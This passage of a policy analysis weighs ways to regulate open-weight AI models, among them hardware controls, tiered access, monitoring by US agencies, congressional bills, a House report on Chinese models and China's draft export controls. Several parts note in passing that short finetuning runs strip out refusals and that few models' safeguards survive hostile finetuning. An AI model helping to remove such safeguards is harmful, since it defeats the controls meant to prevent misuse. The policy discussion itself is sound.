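Both show that people evade restrictions, but not how many complied, so neither shows that evasion cancels out the benefits. GPUs and office chatbots also differ from open weights. A file is probably easier to smuggle than a shipment of processors, which favours Gomes's argument, but someone first has to leak or steal it. Gomes accepts that approved alternatives, such as subsidised use of monitored cloud computers, could help, since most people with lawful aims would then have little reason to go elsewhere.

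Gomes's other main argument, described earlier, is that finetuning weakens closed models too, so limiting distribution would not solve that problem. He would put the controls in the hardware instead. Future chips could keep a verifiable record of their training runs and limit large jobs that nobody has approved, with oversight from an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. This might suit the few companies that train leading models, but it suits home finetuning much less well because the cards people already own have no such controls. Gomes acknowledges the difficulties of older hardware and civil liberties, but a limit on large jobs would also miss the short runs that remove refusals.

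### Tiered access

Toh and Jain propose a three-tier system in which what people can do with a model depends on how capable and dangerous it is.

| Tier | Intended for | Weights | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | students, teachers, the public | open | anonymous use is acceptable |
| Exploration | researchers, developers, businesses | open or restricted, depending on the model | registration and usage records that tighten with capability |
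| Frontier | vetted organisations | not publicly downloadable | identity checks, full logging, access that the host can withdraw |

One proposal would assign each system to a tier using four tests: its capability, how independently it acts, how serious its field of use is, and its declared purpose together with its safety record. The strictest result would decide the tier, so a company could not get a powerful model into the learning tier by calling it educational. The proposal recommends that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, set the tiers, because developers would be judging themselves and regulators tend to be slow.

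The safety record includes whether a model's safeguards survive hostile finetuning. A model that fails would get the narrowest access its tier permits, or move up a tier until its developer supplied better evidence. The test is sensible for open releases, but at present it would do little to distinguish between models because hardly any would pass. Regulators would have to either restrict nearly everything above the learning tier or ignore the test and judge models by capability alone.

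Finetuning can also make the testers' classification outdated, because a customer can train a downloadable exploration-tier model until it belongs in the tier above. Few outsiders could match what Z.ai did with GLM-5.2, so regulators could leave a margin below the frontier tier for what well-equipped finetuners might add, though they would have to guess how large to make it. The scheme also needs foreign cooperation, because a Chinese developer could publish weights that an American institute had placed in the top tier.

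### Watching first and acting later

The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) found in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but it did not rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence about the risks, and to be ready to act as models became more capable.

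With this approach, a government does not have to give up the benefits of openness to prevent harms that may never happen. CAISI, which like the NTIA is part of the Commerce Department, now provides some of the capacity the NTIA wanted by testing foreign open-weight models and publishing the results.

But CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 almost three weeks after the weights were released, too late to inform anything but decisions about later models. A government that waits for proof of serious harm will therefore let at least one harmful model through. To avoid that, it has to act on test results before anyone is hurt, and accept that it will sometimes block a model that would have done more good than harm. Deciding in advance which results would trigger a restriction would make the policy more predictable for developers, though the NTIA's advice leaves the hardest part of that decision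 for later.

### Strengthening society's defences

In the Lawfare column mentioned earlier, Uren calls keeping dangerous models from criminals a lost cause. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly called on organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren interprets this as an admission that the agencies can no longer keep these abilities from criminals, and thinks governments should focus on securing public and private computer systems.

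Better defences work against every attacker, including those who use closed models, stolen weights or no AI at all, so they would be worth having under any of the policies discussed here. Whether they can replace restriction depends on the threat. Companies can fix many software flaws in days, but new antiviral drugs take years to develop, and no software update protects a woman from a fake nude image made with a finetuned model. Uren's column is about cyberattacks, and his argument does not easily apply to biology.

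Some advocates want the law to encourage open release. In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposed a "safe harbor" for open weights, meaning legal protection that developers usually receive if they meet certain conditions. The institute, a conservative American think tank, notes that Chinese laboratories have become the default source of open-weight models worldwide. A safe harbor could bring more American models onto the market. But if it covered harm done with finetuned versions, victims would often have nobody to sue, since the person who did the finetuning may be anonymous or have no money.

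### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals for regulating leading AI models in the US. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models. None had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | independent organisations | government could block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
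| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | independent organisations | developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | government evaluators inside companies | models would have to meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block release |

The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft and the only one of the three with support from both parties. The FRONTIER Act also began with bipartisan support. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the July version. But Obernolte, the Republican who led that version, had not joined the revised bill. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest proposal and its timetable its biggest weakness. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency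 halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to begin.

Hashim and colleagues mention no separate rules for open weights or derivatives in any of the three, but the powers they describe would affect open models differently from closed ones. A power to block release matters more for an open model, because nobody can stop it after release. An emergency order issued then could shut down only the developer's own service and the official downloads.

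The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. For open-weight developers, the effect depends largely on whether a modified version still counts as their model. If it does, a company could be liable for the behaviour of a version it has never seen, and might stop publishing weights. If it does not, a user could remove the original developer's liability with an hour of finetuning. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, tried to settle this by the size of the modification. According to Gomes, the EU's revised product liability rules put more of the burden on whoever supplies the modified model, but liability does little about misuse by people with no business to protect. A rule about unintended actions also may not apply to someone who deliberately finetunes a model for crime, because that person intends the result.

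Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier Senate bill, introduced in 2025 by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, that explicitly covers open release. Developers could not deploy a covered model without complying with a federal testing programme, and publishing the weights would count as deployment. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. These rules would apply equally to open and closed developers, but only closed developers could come into compliance after release by switching the model off.

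States could go further than any of the three current proposals, all of which would leave stronger state laws in place. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" for state protections in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A state could presumably add its own rules on open weights, but it would have even less influence than Congress over a developer in Beijing.

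### The House chairmen's report

The two House chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, want to restrict models by country of origin. Their committees spent seven months investigating the spread of Chinese open-weight models among American companies. They compare it to the spread of Huawei's telephone network equipment, which was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace equipment from Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE.

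They argue that a model would be harder to remove than a radio on a mast, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. They also think the low prices may not last, since some Chinese developers' new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. And they cite attacks on several large South Korean banks in September and October 2026, in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This link between the attacks and an openly available model is more specific than any made for GLM-5.3. But DeepSeek also sells access to models on its own servers, so the attacks may not have depended on downloadable weights.

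The chairmen's recommendations fall under five headings:

- build an American alternative
- know which models are running
- share information about threats and strengthen defences
- punish the illicit copying of American models' abilities
- set lasting rules and work with allies

According to The Record, the proposals include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports the chairmen's warning that removing the models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) says the committees examined whether American firms have to choose between expensive closed American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. Another bill, which was moving through Congress in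 September, would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

A rule based on origin has little to do with how dangerous a model is. It would cover a weak Chinese model but not an American model that was good at attacking software. It also requires a decision about which derived models count as Chinese. A contractor might not know whether Thinking Machines' Inkling, which learned partly from a Chinese model's output, counts as American. Models finetuned directly from Chinese weights are easier to classify in principle, but the tools for tracing a model's ancestry are unreliable when someone wants to hide it.

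Removing Chinese models from American systems would not stop foreign attackers from using them. The chairmen's plan addresses dependence and hidden behaviour in American systems more directly than misuse. More American open models would help companies switch, but would also give everyone, including criminals, more weights to finetune.

### China's draft export controls

The argument that foreign developers will publish anyway depends on what the Chinese government allows. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft would exempt technology that is already public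 through open-source releases or papers, and offer simplified licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

The exemption covers weights that are already in circulation, which no export rule could recall. A new model's weights are not public until the developer publishes them, so the first release of a model that uses a listed technology may need a licence. "Simplified" could mean anything from a form to a real review. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), an article from the newsletter ChinaTalk, adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

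The draft will change little for people who finetune Chinese models abroad if Beijing approves nearly every release. If Beijing holds back the most capable models, American restrictions would become more effective, because a foreign substitute would no longer appear within months. Holding them back would also hurt countries that rely on Chinese weights, and would show that the House chairmen were right that Beijing can change the terms once others depend on its models.

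### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Several of these disputes are about facts. People disagree about the marginal risk of open releases, though better trials and investigations of real attacks could narrow that disagreement. They also disagree about whether capable models help attackers or defenders more, whether restriction drives people to less visible suppliers, and whether anyone can build safeguards that survive finetuning. Such safeguards would remove much of the case for restricting release.

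Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Suppose both sides agreed that publishing a certain model would help millions of people and slightly raise the chance of a catastrophe. They could still disagree about whether to publish it, because some people will accept a small risk of disaster for a large, likely benefit and others won't. They could also disagree about who should carry the burden of proof when the facts are uncertain, and about whether they would rather trust a dangerous tool to a few companies that a government can supervise or to a very large number of people whom nobody can supervise.

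National interest divides people as well. When DeepSeek published a strong reasoning model in January 2025, Gomes saw evidence that countries without great wealth or computing power might still take part in advanced AI. The House chairmen see the spread of such models as a Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. Both could be right and still want different policies, because Gomes is concerned for countries with almost no GPUs, while the chairmen are concerned for the United States, which has most of them.
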